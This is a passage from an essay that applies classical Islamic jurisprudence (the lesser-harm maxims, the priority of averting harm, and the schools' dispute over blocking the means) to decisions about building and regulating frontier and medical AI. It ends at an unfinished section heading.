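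Article 23 adds that a permission lapses when the reason for it disappears. Once the vulnerable systems have moved, the companies would lose their excuse for secrecy and should publish. Their statement gives no date for publication.

### The argument from a careless rival

Anthropic and OpenAI also argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A broader version of this argument says that a careful developer must build dangerous AI because a careless one otherwise will. As a lesser-harm argument, it runs as follows:

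1. Somebody will build dangerous AI whatever the careful developer does.
2. A careless developer's system would do more harm than a careful developer's.
3. By building its own system, the careful developer will displace the careless one or make it safer.
4. When harm is unavoidable, one may cause a lesser harm to prevent a greater one.
5. The careful developer may therefore build.

The fourth premise is the rule in Articles 27 to 29. To show that the developer must build, the argument can rely on Muhsin and colleagues, who hold that choosing the lesser of two unequal harms is a duty.

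The closest classical parallel is a fatwa by Ibn Taymiyya, available in English in an annex to *Priorities of The Islamic Movement in The Coming Phase*. An official was responsible for estates whose inhabitants paid heavy state taxes. He could cancel half the taxes, and he knew that if he resigned, the injustice would stay the same or grow worse. Ibn Taymiyya allowed him to keep the post, even though he would still collect the other half.

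The official was reducing an existing injustice, whereas a developer creates a new danger. By staying, he also kept a worse official out, because only one person could hold the post. A developer doesn't keep anyone out of the industry merely by building a model.

#### Whether the harm is unavoidable

Developers can negotiate with one another, and governments can stop them, whereas sailors cannot negotiate with a storm or stop it. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography work and has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company paused. Soghoian cites a later Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down. Either way, a state has some power over the developers in its territory, including careless ones.

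It has much less power over developers abroad, so the first premise is more plausible when the careless rival is foreign. Even then, removing the harm comes before choosing the lesser harm. A developer that relies on this argument should press for binding limits on everyone. If it lobbies against them, it helps make the first premise true.

#### Whether the developer created the necessity

The Quran (2:173) excuses a starving person who eats forbidden food only if that person neither desires it nor transgresses. Shafi'i jurists infer that a man who runs out of food on a sinful journey, such as a robbery, loses the excuse until he repents. Hanafis let him eat. On the Shafi'i view, it matters how a developer came to be in a race. If two developers each say they cannot stop because of the other, each has helped create the necessity that both claim. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that competitive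 pressure and Anthropic's retreat from unilateral safety constraints discourage restraint. But they do not accept such pressure as an excuse, and they call it negligence to put immature systems into risky settings for speed or profit.

Someone who creates a danger may still have to cause a lesser harm to prevent a greater one. A man who sets a house on fire ought to rescue the people inside, even if he has to break a neighbour's door to reach them. He remains to blame for the fire and must pay for the door. Similarly, a developer that helped start an AI race might still have to take the least harmful course now open to it, but it could not use necessity to escape blame for the race. It would owe compensation whether or not it was to blame, since Article 33 makes a hungry man pay for the bread he takes even when his hunger is not his fault.

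#### Whether another developer adds to the danger

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the third premise. Suppose the careless developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the careful developer's has a 4 per cent chance, independently of each other. If the careful developer displaces its rival, the overall risk falls to 4 per cent. If both build, it rises to 13.6 per cent. If the careful developer can lower the risk only by displacing its rival, entering the race does so only when the chance of displacement is above 37.5 per cent. If it instead makes the rival safer, for instance by sharing safety methods, it must cut the rival's risk from 10 per cent to below 6.25 per cent. These figures leave out the possibility that a new competitor makes the others hurry, or that a careless rival steals the careful developer's work.

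If the careful developer's system would be just as dangerous as its rival's, Article 25 rules out building it. The developer does not have to choose between two equal harms, because it can decline to build.

Islamic law also distinguishes between causing a harm and failing to prevent someone else from causing it. Under Article 90, if one man digs a well in the road and another drives an animal into it, the second man is liable. By the same reasoning, a developer that stays out of the race is not liable for what a careless rival builds, but it would be liable for its own system. A defender of the race argument can reply that Article 28 expressly allows people to commit the lesser evil, and that Ibn Taymiyya's official went on collecting taxes himself. This reply is convincing when only money is at stake, but it is weaker when the lesser evil may kill people, because a person may not kill an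 innocent even when threatened. Surgeons lawfully expose patients to risk, which is different from killing them, but their patients normally agree to the operation. Most people whom a dangerous AI system would endanger have not agreed to the risk.

Even a successful race argument would justify less than developers might want. Article 22 would limit the developer to what it needs to displace or restrain the careless rival, which may not include selling the system to the public. Under Article 23, the permission would end when the rival stopped. A developer that relied on the argument would need to say in advance what would count as the rival stopping, and let outsiders check whether that had happened.

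## Averting harm before securing benefit

Most AI systems do both good and harm, and the maxims for choosing between harms do not cover such cases. For these, jurists cite another maxim, *dar' al-mafasid muqaddam 'ala jalb al-masalih*, "averting harms comes before securing benefits". Some versions, including one Kamali quotes, are slightly milder and call averting harm *awla*, "more fitting". Jurists don't apply the maxim literally. Doing so would forbid nearly every useful technology, since cars, antibiotics and electricity all kill people. The difficulty is working out how much priority jurists give to averting harm.

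### What the proofs support

Quran 2:219 is the proof that bears most directly on cases that involve both harm and benefit. When people ask the Prophet about wine and gambling, God tells him to answer that both contain great sin and some benefit, but that "their sin is greater than their benefit". Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1262), a Shafi'i jurist who wrote a book on benefits and harms, took the benefits to be the profits of the wine trade and the gambler's winnings.

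The verse explains what is wrong with wine by comparing its sin with its benefit. If harm had strict priority, so that any harm overrode any benefit, mentioning the sin would have been enough. The verse concerns only a case where the harm is greater, so it doesn't rule out strict priority in other cases. But it doesn't support strict priority either, because someone who gave harm no priority and simply weighed the two sides would reach the same verdict on wine. On the usual account, some Muslims kept drinking after this verse until a later one (5:90) told them to avoid wine altogether.

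Another common proof is Quran 6:108, which forbids Muslims to insult other people's idols because those people might insult God in return. Muslimah.or.id's *Menolak Mafsadat Didahulukan daripada Mengambil Manfaat* (in Indonesian) explains that insulting idols has some benefit but protecting God's name from insult has a greater one, so this proof also depends on which benefit is larger.

The best evidence for giving harm extra weight is a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection, in which the Prophet told his followers to avoid whatever he forbade, but to do what he commanded only as far as they were able. Jurists infer that the law puts more weight on prohibitions than on commands, and Islamonweb's *Sub-Maxims Related to the Prevention of Harm Before Occurrence* gives this as the reason for the maxim. To extend this to harms and benefits, they also need the premise that what God commands brings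 benefit and what he forbids brings harm. *Avoidance Of Disadvantage Has Priority Over Considerations Of Benefit*, a chapter on Twelver jurisprudence, sets out this premise.

This argument has a gap when applied to a new technology. Even if everything God forbids is harmful, it does not follow that people must treat everything harmful as forbidden. No text forbids AI, so pointing to a harm is not enough to justify treating AI as strictly as something a text prohibits. Ibn Taymiyya also disputed the inference from the hadith, arguing in a separate treatise that doing what God commands matters more, as a class, than avoiding what he forbids.

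The classical manuals qualify this maxim. Al-Suyuti (d. 1505), who wrote one of the standard Shafi'i collections of maxims, said that when a harm and a benefit conflict, averting the harm *usually* comes first. The Hanafi Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563) repeated the qualification and added that a benefit may prevail because it is greater than the harm. One of his examples is a lie that reconciles two people.

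### Three readings and one example

Jurists and modern writers use the maxim in ways that fit at least three readings:

- **Veto:** any significant harm defeats any benefit.
- **Tie-breaker:** the larger side wins, and harm wins when the two are equal or nearly so.
- **Weighting:** a unit of harm counts for more than a unit of benefit, so a benefit must be several times larger to prevail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a health ministry is considering a diagnostic system. Each year the system would save some patients by catching diseases that doctors miss, and kill others by misleading doctors who would have been right. The ministry regards ten or more deaths as significant and figures within 10 per cent of each other as nearly equal. On the weighting reading, it gives each death the system causes the same weight as three it prevents.

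| Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Veto | Tie-breaker | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| 105 | 100 | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| 200 | 100 | Forbid | Permit | Forbid |
| 400 | 100 | Forbid | Permit | Permit |
| 10 | 5 | Permit | Permit | Forbid |

The readings first give different results when the system prevents twice as many deaths as it causes. When it prevents four times as many, only the veto still forbids it. In the last row, the weighting reading is stricter than the veto. Five deaths fall below the ministry's threshold, so the veto does not apply, but they still count triple under the weighting reading.

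The three readings differ in how much weight they give harm relative to benefit. If *B* is the benefit and *H* the harm, the ministry may proceed when *B* > *kH*, where *k* is the amount of benefit needed to offset one unit of harm. In this example, the tie-breaker sets *k* at 1.1 and the weighting reading sets it at 3. The veto makes *k* infinite once the harm is significant. An argument about "the priority of averting harm" is therefore about the size of *k*, which the maxim's wording does not specify.

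Jurists would also object to some uses of such arithmetic. Al-Haj (2025), in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*, quotes Ibn Daqiq al-Id (d. 1302), who thought that reason alone could not establish the number, size and rank of benefits and harms. Revelation might rank one thing above another even when the two look equal to us. The table avoids most of this problem by comparing deaths with deaths, but a cure and a loss of privacy or faith have no such common unit.

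### How jurists treated mixed cases

Under Izz al-Din's own rule for cases that mix benefit and harm, people should secure the benefit and avoid the harm if they can do both. If they cannot, and the harm is greater, they should avert it and accept the loss of the benefit. He cites the verse on wine for this. If the benefit is greater, they should secure it and accept the harm. One of his examples is cutting off a diseased hand to save a life, provided that the patient will probably survive. When benefit and harm are equal, he does not give priority to averting harm, and says that one may choose between them or suspend judgment.

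Ibn Taymiyya likewise held that when a good and an evil are inseparable, the stronger prevails. In the chapter that al-Haj translates, he allows a bad act if it brings a greater benefit than avoiding it would, and there is no other way to obtain that benefit. People in a drought, for example, rightly see rain as a mercy, even though some will use the harvest to strengthen their injustice.

Al-Shatibi's argument that no benefit or harm in this world is pure creates a deeper difficulty for the veto. Food, housing and marriage all take labour and trouble, and most harmful things bring some pleasure or ease, so people call a thing beneficial or harmful according to which side predominates. If he is right, a veto on all harm would forbid eating. Limiting the veto to *significant* harm avoids this result but requires a threshold that the maxim does not provide. Al-Shatibi's view also suggests that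 weighing happens before the maxim applies, since a jurist has to compare the two sides before calling something a harm. The maxim would then matter mainly when neither side clearly predominates.

That is close to the tie-breaker, which also has support in modern legal theory. Shah's (2019) review of Abdul Aziz bin Sattam's *Sharia and the Concept of Benefit* lists the conditions that Sattam draws from classical works. One is that securing a benefit must not lead to "an equal or larger" harm, so a smaller harm does not rule the benefit out.

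The tie-breaker reading is therefore the best supported of the three. The weighting reading is also plausible, because it would explain why al-Suyuti wrote "usually" and why jurists think the law gives more importance to prohibitions. But the jurists gave no figure for the extra weight, so a regulator who chose a weight of 3 rather than 2 would have to defend the choice on other grounds.

### The Yaqeen Institute's strong statement

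The fullest recent paper on Islamic law and AI comes closest to the veto. AbuTaleb and colleagues, writing for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, say that when an AI application offers benefits but poses significant risks of harm, Islamic law puts preventing the harm first, even if the benefits are lost. Their example is a system that could improve children's education but might expose them to harmful content. They give priority to preventing the exposure without asking how much the children would learn, how often they would see the content, or how harmful it would be.

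The same paper treats Quran 2:219 as the model for weighing benefits against harms, and it permits scholars to use AI for research despite a long list of dangers. It therefore applies the maxim more flexibly than it states it. The education example may be meant only as a quick illustration, but if a regulator adopted it as a rule, it would forbid children to use the internet and probably libraries.

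AbuTaleb and colleagues also say that definite harms take precedence over speculative benefits. This is easier to accept, since few people would take a certain loss for an unlikely gain. But it does not help much with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because that harm is more speculative than the benefits.

### What medical AI adds to the benefit side

Medicine most clearly shows the benefits that a very strict reading of the maxim might forgo. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients in steps. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its diagnosis as results come in.

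The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises. Physicians and the AI started with limited information and had to request the rest. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83.2 per cent of the difficult cases right, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On the emergency cases, it scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references got 22 per cent of the difficult cases right.

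One patient in the study had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. Zimubang's Chinese article *A Top Journal Vindicates the "AI Doctor"* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model GPT-5, working alone, investigated nerve disease and never found the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had undergone a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, so it ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

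These figures measure diagnosis from records, which is only part of curing a patient. The researchers compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not measure whether patients lived longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Still, a gap of more than 30 percentage points on ordinary emergency cases is large enough that a jurist could not reasonably treat the benefit as zero.

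Ibn Taymiyya's ruling on medicine suggests two tests for this evidence. He forbade impure substances as medicine because the cure was uncertain and other treatments might replace them. Al-Haj thinks this was probably right at the time but is not necessarily right now, since insulin and some antibiotics work with near certainty. Some later jurists from the schools that had forbidden such medicines accordingly allowed them when a patient needs one and has no alternative. A regulator could likewise ask how reliably medical AI helps and whether anything less dangerous could do the same work.

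The test of alternatives matters especially for frontier AI, although applying it there goes beyond what these jurists wrote. MAI-DxO has one underlying model play five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the others' reasoning, and Zimubang credits this arrangement for the scurvy diagnosis. If developers can get such results by organising existing models better, only the additional cures that a more dangerous model would bring count in favour of building it.

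Suppose that a new frontier model would lead to additional cures that save 200,000 lives over ten years, but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives. The benefit is twice the harm, as in the third row of the table, so the tie-breaker permits the model and the weighting reading forbids it. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is a million lives and both readings forbid the model. If it is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 10,000 lives and both permit it. The veto forbids the model in all three cases, unless the chance is small enough to make even a catastrophe count as insignificant.

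Classical jurists did not multiply probabilities by deaths in this way, and some would surely reject the method. But the example suggests that the estimate of risk often matters more than whether the maxim is read as a tie-breaker or as a weighting. A weight of 3 changes the result by roughly a factor of three, while informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more.

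### Whether a forgone cure is itself a harm

A developer could object that the maxim doesn't help decide whether to block a model. If a regulator blocks a model that would have cured people of fatal illnesses, those people die. Calling their deaths a "forgone benefit" and the deaths a model causes a "harm" seems arbitrary, and it would let the regulator win the argument by choosing the labels.

The objection has good support in the juristic sources. Al-Ghazali, as Shah reports, held that removing a harm is itself a benefit. Muhsin and colleagues mention scholars who consider the maxim on eliminating harm half of fiqh, because every ruling either does good or prevents harm. Al-Subki went further and observed that the whole law could be reduced to securing benefits, since averting harm is one of them. Conversely, Ibn Taymiyya wrote that leaving out an obligatory good causes harm. If one can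 describe every harm averted as a benefit and many lost benefits as harms, a rule that ranks one above the other needs an independent way to tell them apart.

Someone defending the maxim could appeal to the difference between acting and failing to act. On this view, a developer who releases a dangerous model causes its harm, while a regulator who blocks it only fails to prevent disease. Islamic law does hold people more responsible for what they cause, as the case of the well in the road illustrated, but it does not excuse every omission. Hanbali jurists held a man liable if he refused spare food to a starving person who then died. Al-Ghazali counted medicine as a communal duty, meaning the whole community sins if nobody provides it. Blocking a model is also an act. The defense works best for luxuries and worst for cures, the benefits developers most often cite.

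The defender might instead measure harm against the status quo. A patient whose illness is incurable today is no worse off if a cure never arrives, but a bystander whom the model kills is much worse off. Kamali's *Qawaid al Fiqh* gives a maxim under which the status quo is presumed to continue until someone shows that it has changed. This seems to favour the defender's baseline, but the presumption is about facts, such as whether a debt still exists, and does not make the status quo good. The baseline also changes once hospitals rely on a system. Withdrawing the system would then make patients worse off, so the maxim on averting harm would count against withdrawal, though it had earlier counted against adoption. A regulator who accepts the defender's reply therefore has a strong reason to act before a technology spreads.

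A more persuasive distinction is who bears the risk. One of Al-Haj's limits on weighing is that nobody may save himself by sacrificing another. Consent matters here, as it did for the race argument, because patients agree to risky treatment but most people a dangerous model would endanger have not agreed to the risk. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, since almost everyone will eventually be ill and could gain from the cures, but people do not consent to a risk just because they might benefit from it.

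The last reply is that a society can recover from a late cure but not from its own destruction. The patients who die waiting cannot recover either, so their deaths still count as harm. But the reply does show that the regulator is often choosing between releasing a model now and releasing it later, in which case waiting forgoes only the lives the model would save during the delay. In the earlier example, the model would save 20,000 people a year and carry a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. A two-year delay would mean about 40,000 more deaths, but if safety work during that time halved the chance of catastrophe, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation. The regulator should then wait, even if every forgone cure counts fully as a harm.

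If the safety work cut the chance by only a quarter, it would save 25,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the 40,000 patients who would die because of the delay. A regulator who accepted the objection would release the model. A regulator who still gave deaths from the model three times the weight of deaths from the delay would wait, but would have to justify the delay to those patients with more than the wording of the maxim.

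## Blocking the means to harm and the dispute between the schools

Under the maxim on averting harm, a jurist compares the good and bad effects of a single act. But a lawful act can also lead to a harmful one, often committed by someone else. Selling a sword is lawful, for example, but during a civil war the buyer will probably use it to kill. Jurists may forbid such an act under the doctrine of blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*). Malikis and Hanbalis count this doctrine among the sources of law. Shafi'is and Hanafis do not, although they often reach the same results, and the Zahiri jurist Ibn Hazm rejected it entirely. They disagree about how much a jurist may restrict people's freedom because of a predicted harm.

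### The means, the link and the end

The modern scholar Muhammad Hisham al-Burhani divides the doctrine into three parts, and *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ* (Shamsuddin, 2024) adopts his division. The means is a voluntary act that is lawful in itself and has some benefit. The end is something the law forbids. The link is a strong likelihood that the means will lead to the end.

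The doctrine applies only to means that are lawful in themselves, not to acts that are wrong whatever their consequences. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), Ibn Taymiyya's best-known pupil, blurred this point by listing drinking wine, slander and adultery among the means to harm. The twentieth-century Egyptian jurist Muhammad Abu Zahra objected that these are evils in their own right, and Salleh, Kashim and colleagues (2019), in *Theory and Application of Sadd al-Dhara'i' (Blocking the Means) in Shafi'iyya School*, agree with him. The distinction affects what a jurist must prove, since forbidding wine requires only the text about wine, while forbidding the sale of grapes requires evidence about what the buyer will do with them.

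Legal tricks (*hiyal*) also use lawful acts to reach forbidden ends. For example, a man who has divorced his wife three times may not remarry her until she has been married to someone else. If another man marries her only to divorce her and send her back, he is using a trick. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995) distinguishes tricks from blocked means by intention. A trick requires a deliberate plan to evade the law, but a jurist can block a means even when the person using it has no such plan.

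*The Tenth Source*, a chapter on Maliki legal theory, gives one example of a good intention with a harmful result and one of a harmful intention with a good result. A Muslim who insults idols out of sincere devotion may mean well, but the act is forbidden because idolaters may insult God in reply. A merchant who cuts his prices to hurt a competitor sins by intending harm, but his sales remain valid because his customers benefit and prices may fall generally.

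### Scriptural proofs

The example of the idols comes from Quran 6:108, which jurists also cite for the maxim on averting harm. Their other main proof is Quran 2:104. Muslims used to say *ra'ina*, "attend to us", when they wanted the Prophet to listen. According to the commentators, some of his Jewish opponents used the same word to mock him. The verse tells Muslims to instead say *unzurna*, which means much the same.

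Both verses forbid harmless speech because of what other people do with it, but neither concerns a remote danger. The idolaters had reportedly threatened to curse God unless Muslims stopped cursing their gods, and the Prophet's opponents were already misusing *ra'ina*. The verses were also easy for Muslims to obey, since they could say *unzurna* instead.

The Malay article *Pemikiran Imam al-Syafi'i Mengenai Sadd al-Dhara'i' Sebagai Sumber Hukum* (Wan Hassan, Abdullah and Man, 2008) also cites a hadith in which the Prophet called it a major sin for a man to curse his own parents. His listeners asked how anyone could do that. He explained that a man curses someone else's father, and that person then curses the man's father.

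God or the Prophet made all these prohibitions, so they do not show that jurists may add others. Supporters base that claim on what the Companions did after the Prophet's death. Uthman, the third caliph, kept one written form of the Quran and had the others burned to prevent quarrels over how to recite it. The Companions also agreed to execute every member of a group that killed one person, because otherwise murderers could escape the penalty by acting together.

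The Companions' ruling on deathbed divorce is the most useful precedent. If a man irrevocably divorced his wife during his final illness, they let her inherit because the divorce might have been a way to disinherit her. They did not require proof that he had intended this. The disputed uses of the doctrine likewise change the legal effect of a lawful act because people could easily abuse it.

### Al-Qarafi's three classes

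Al-Qarafi sorted means by how far jurists agree about them:

- **Means that all jurists block.** Nobody may dig a well in a public road, poison people's food, or insult idols in front of people known to insult God in return.
- **Means that all jurists leave open.** People may grow grapes although someone could make wine from them, and may share a house although the residents could commit adultery.
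- **Disputed means.** The main example is a kind of credit sale that can conceal a loan at interest.

The translation in *The Tenth Source* describes insulting idols when it is not known how the listener will react. Shamsuddin and Salleh et al. both say that the reaction is known, which fits better with the examples of the well and the poison, where harm is nearly certain. If they are right, the consensus covers only predictable harm.

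It is harder to explain why jurists allow people to grow grapes. Any one farmer's grapes may be unlikely to become wine, but if a whole country grows grapes, someone will certainly make wine. The low chance of wine from any one vineyard therefore can't be the only reason jurists allow them all. Shamsuddin says that acts of this class are allowed because their benefits outweigh the possible harm. Jurists can also block a narrower act, as Malikis and Hanbalis do when they forbid selling grapes to a winemaker. This prevents some of the harm without depriving everyone else of fruit.

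### A sale that works like a loan

Islamic law forbids *riba* (usury), which includes charging interest on a loan. In al-Qarafi's example of a disputed means, two lawful sales have the same effect as a loan with interest. A trader sells cloth to a customer for 10 dirhams, due in a month, then buys it back before the month is over for 5 dirhams in cash.

| Step | Trader | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sale on credit | Hands over the cloth | Takes the cloth and owes 10 |
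| Repurchase for cash | Pays 5 and takes back the cloth | Returns the cloth and receives 5 |
| End of the month | Receives 10 | Pays 10 |
| Overall | Has the cloth and gains 5 | Has no cloth and loses 5 |

The customer has borrowed 5 dirhams and repaid 10, which is 100 per cent interest for a month or less. The cloth made no difference to the result. If the trader had bought it back for 10, the same steps would have produced an interest-free loan.

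The parties may still be innocent. The customer might have bought the cloth to make clothes, then fallen ill and needed money quickly. The price of cloth might have fallen since then, making 5 dirhams a fair offer. A judge who looked only at the two contracts could not tell this customer from a borrower. The schools disagree about what the judge should do.

### The Malikis and Hanbalis

Malik forbade the arrangement. *The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for his view. First, people use such sales to charge interest so often that the law should guard against it, even if most of the sales are honest. Second, the presumption that a sale is lawful conflicts with the duty not to harm others, and the duty prevails because there are so many bad results. Third, the Prophet forbade acts that often lead to wrongdoing, even though they don't make it probable. For example, he told lenders not to accept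 gifts from their debtors unless they counted the gift towards repayment.

The debtor's gift is the best evidence because it closely resembles the credit sale. A debtor may give a present out of gratitude or as disguised interest, and the lender has to refuse it in either case. In *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, Kamali prefers the Maliki and Hanbali view on similar grounds. He finds evidence in the sunna that the likelihood of evil can override an act's original permissibility, even when nobody can prove that evil will follow.

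Ibn al-Qayyim gave the doctrine its most ambitious defence. He argued that a king who forbade his soldiers something but allowed them every means of getting it would be contradicting himself. He added that a doctor keeps a patient away from whatever would bring the illness back. He supported this argument with 99 examples from scripture and early practice, and called blocking the means a quarter of the religion.

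His comparisons are persuasive when the means has little use except to reach the forbidden end, but less so when it has many good uses. For example, a king who forbids theft does not contradict himself by letting his soldiers visit the market, even though they could steal there.

Ibn al-Qayyim's own classification partly allows for this. Leaving aside the acts that are evil in themselves, he had three kinds of means:

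- **Lawful acts that someone uses for a bad purpose**, such as a sale intended to produce interest.
- **Lawful acts done without a bad purpose that usually do more harm than good**, such as insulting idols in front of their worshippers.
- **Lawful acts that may do harm but bring more benefit**, such as looking at a woman one hopes to marry.

He would block the first two and leave the last open. The first gives intention more weight than the usual Maliki account does. Salleh and colleagues contrast him with al-Shatibi, who classified acts by their results and graded them by how likely the harm was. In the cloth example, Ibn al-Qayyim objects to people who use the sale to obtain interest, whereas Malik's objection applies even to parties who had no such plan.

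### The Shafi'is and Hanafis

Al-Shafi'i (d. 820), the founder of the Shafi'i school, allowed the sale and the repurchase. In his book *al-Umm*, which Salleh and colleagues quote, he argued that legal judgments must follow what is apparent because only God knows what is hidden. Only something in the contract itself could invalidate it, not suspicion, custom, or what the parties did before or afterwards.

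This rule lets people know when a contract is valid, and it protects the customer who honestly changed his mind. It also lets a disguised lender collect his interest through the courts. Al-Shafi'i did not necessarily approve of that lender. A modern writer cited by Salleh and colleagues takes him to mean that a sale intended as usury is a sin for which the trader would answer to God, even though the sale is legally valid and a judge would make the customer pay.

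Modern Shafi'is disagree about whether their school uses the doctrine at all. Carr, in *Does the Shafi'i school use Sadd al-Dharia' as a source of law?*, says it does not. He says the school treats the fear that a lawful act will lead to a forbidden one as conjecture unless a text or proof supports it. Salleh and colleagues think al-Shafi'i accepted the doctrine in some cases. They point out that his school forbids selling weapons to an enemy and advises people excused from the Friday prayer to pray discreetly, so that nobody suspects them of neglecting it.

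Their strongest evidence is a passage in *al-Umm* about a man who keeps herders from his surplus water and so prevents their animals from using the free pasture nearby. Al-Shafi'i wrote there that the means to something lawful or unlawful resembles the thing itself. But animals cannot graze where they cannot drink, so withholding the water is certain to keep them off the pasture. The passage therefore shows that he would block a means that is sure to do harm, which nobody disputes, but not that he would invalidate a sale on suspicion.

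Kamali and *The Tenth Source* both place Abu Hanifa on al-Shafi'i's side, because he held that a sale stays lawful unless harm is certain or probable. But his school reaches Malik's result in the cloth example. Al-Marghinani (d. 1197), in the standard Hanafi manual *al-Hidaya*, invalidates the repurchase if the customer has not yet paid the original price. His reasons are that the Prophet's widow Aisha reportedly condemned such a deal and that the trader gives nothing in return for the extra money. Neither reason requires a general doctrine of blocking the means.

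### Ibn Hazm's rejection

Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), the most famous Zahiri jurist, thought the doctrine let jurists forbid what God had allowed. Wan Hassan and colleagues report that he cited Quran 16:116, which condemns people who falsely declare things lawful or unlawful, and 10:59, in which such people are asked whether God gave them permission. He also cited 2:29, a proof for the presumption of permissibility, and 6:119, which says that God has explained in detail what he forbids. He concluded that something God has clearly allowed stays lawful unless a text or consensus clearly forbids it, and that a mufti who bans it as a precaution is inventing religion.

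Ibn Hazm also used a hadith that other jurists cite in favour of precaution. In it, the Prophet said that the lawful and the unlawful are clear, with doubtful matters between them. He compared a person who enters doubtful matters to a shepherd who grazes his flock beside a king's private pasture and may soon stray into it. Ibn Hazm agreed that the hadith encourages pious people to keep their distance, but he argued that the land beside the pasture is not part of it, so a shepherd who grazes there has not yet broken the law.

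Wan Hassan and colleagues reply that the verses condemn people who make up prohibitions from their own desires, whereas blocking the means rests on the Quran, the sunna and the Companions' agreement. They add that Ibn Hazm treats every means as a doubtful matter, when many are not. Selling weapons to an enemy in wartime, for example, clearly helps the enemy fight.

The reply about weapons succeeds because the sale's result is obvious. The reply about scripture is weaker because Ibn Hazm, who rejected analogy altogether, could accept that God forbade *ra'ina* and still deny that jurists may forbid other words by the same reasoning. Someone who accepts analogy, as the four Sunni schools do, has much less reason to follow him. Still, his question about permission is fair to ask any mufti who wants to ban something new because it might lead to sin.

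### How much of the dispute is verbal

Many writers think the schools disagree mainly about terminology. Al-Qarafi wrote that Malikis "block means more than others" but are not the only ones who do it. Salleh and colleagues conclude that the dispute concerns the doctrine's name and how to use it. Their view is convincing for harms that are certain or very likely. Every Sunni school forbids digging a well in a public road, whether its jurists cite blocking the means or the ban on endangering others.

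It is much less convincing for the credit sale. Suppose an honest customer sells the cloth back for 5 dirhams, and the trader then sues for the original 10. A Shafi'i judge would order the customer to pay, but a Maliki judge would refuse to enforce the arrangement, whatever the trader and customer had intended.

Another of al-Qarafi's examples is the liability of craftsmen, who work on other people's goods and can alter them so much that the owners no longer recognise them. A dishonest tailor could therefore keep a customer's cloth and claim to have lost it. Hired workers are normally not liable for goods entrusted to them, but Malikis made craftsmen liable to prevent such theft. They also made porters liable for the food they carried, because porters might eat some of it. Al-Shafi'i generally held craftsmen liable only for damage they had caused themselves. The Maliki rule shows that blocking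 a means need not involve a ban, since the tailor can go on working but has to pay if the cloth disappears.

The real disagreement is therefore over lawful acts that often, but not usually, lead to harm. Malikis would restrict everyone who does such an act because of what some people do. Shafi'is would wait for proof against a particular person, and accept that some wrongdoers will escape.

### Resolution 92

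The International Islamic Fiqh Academy considered blocking the means at a session in Abu Dhabi on 1–6 April 1995. In Resolution 92, its council called the doctrine "one of the fundamental principles of Shariah", which supports the Maliki and Hanbali view of its status. The council then repeated al-Qarafi's three classes but did not settle the dispute over the disputed class.

The council also adopted a test for new cases. A means is permissible if it rarely leads to evil or if its benefit outweighs its harm. It is forbidden if it leads to evil certainly or in most cases, or if its harm outweighs its benefit. Each half of the test combines likelihood with a comparison of benefit and harm, and the two can point in different directions:

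| How often the act leads to evil | Benefit is greater | Harm is greater |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Permit | Both rules apply |
| In most cases | Both rules apply | Forbid |

A chemical plant that rarely leaks, but would kill a whole town if it did, might belong in the top right cell. It is permissible because leaks are rare, but also forbidden if one disaster would outweigh everything the plant produces. The council did not say which rule takes priority. The phrase "the harm likely to result" in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's English text could resolve the conflict. If only likely harm counts, the jurist ignores the leak and permits the plant. That reading would also exclude an unlikely catastrophe from advanced AI, a case the council was not considering in 1995.

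Under this test, a jurist judges the credit sale by its results rather than by suspicion. If most such sales conceal interest, the jurist should forbid them. If only some do, the jurist has to weigh the harm of hidden usury against the benefit to people who need to resell goods. The council gave no figures for the harm or the benefit.

### Opening the means

Al-Qarafi held that the means to something obligatory is obligatory, just as the means to something forbidden is forbidden. Muslim men must attend the Friday prayer, so they must also travel to the mosque and stop trading in time to get there. This is called opening the means (*fath al-dhara'i*), and it also applies to communities. A society needs skilled trades such as carpentry, so *The Tenth Source* counts it a communal duty to have enough people practising them, though no particular person has to take one up.

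Jurists also use the principle of opening the means to permit things that are normally forbidden. Muslims may not give money to an enemy, since it strengthens the enemy, but they may pay a ransom to free captives. A state too weak to defend itself may pay a hostile power to leave it alone. These rulings apply the lesser-harm maxims under another name and are subject to the same conditions.

Carr reports that most jurists reject the wider use of the term and confine the doctrine to means that lead to harm. The disagreement has little practical effect, because these jurists can still require the journey to Friday prayer under the separate rule that whatever an obligation depends on is also obligatory.

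If al-Qarafi's reasoning extends to AI, a developer could call a model a means to cures while a regulator calls it a means to crime. As with the maxim on averting harm, choosing a label does not decide the case.

### The Saudi driving ban

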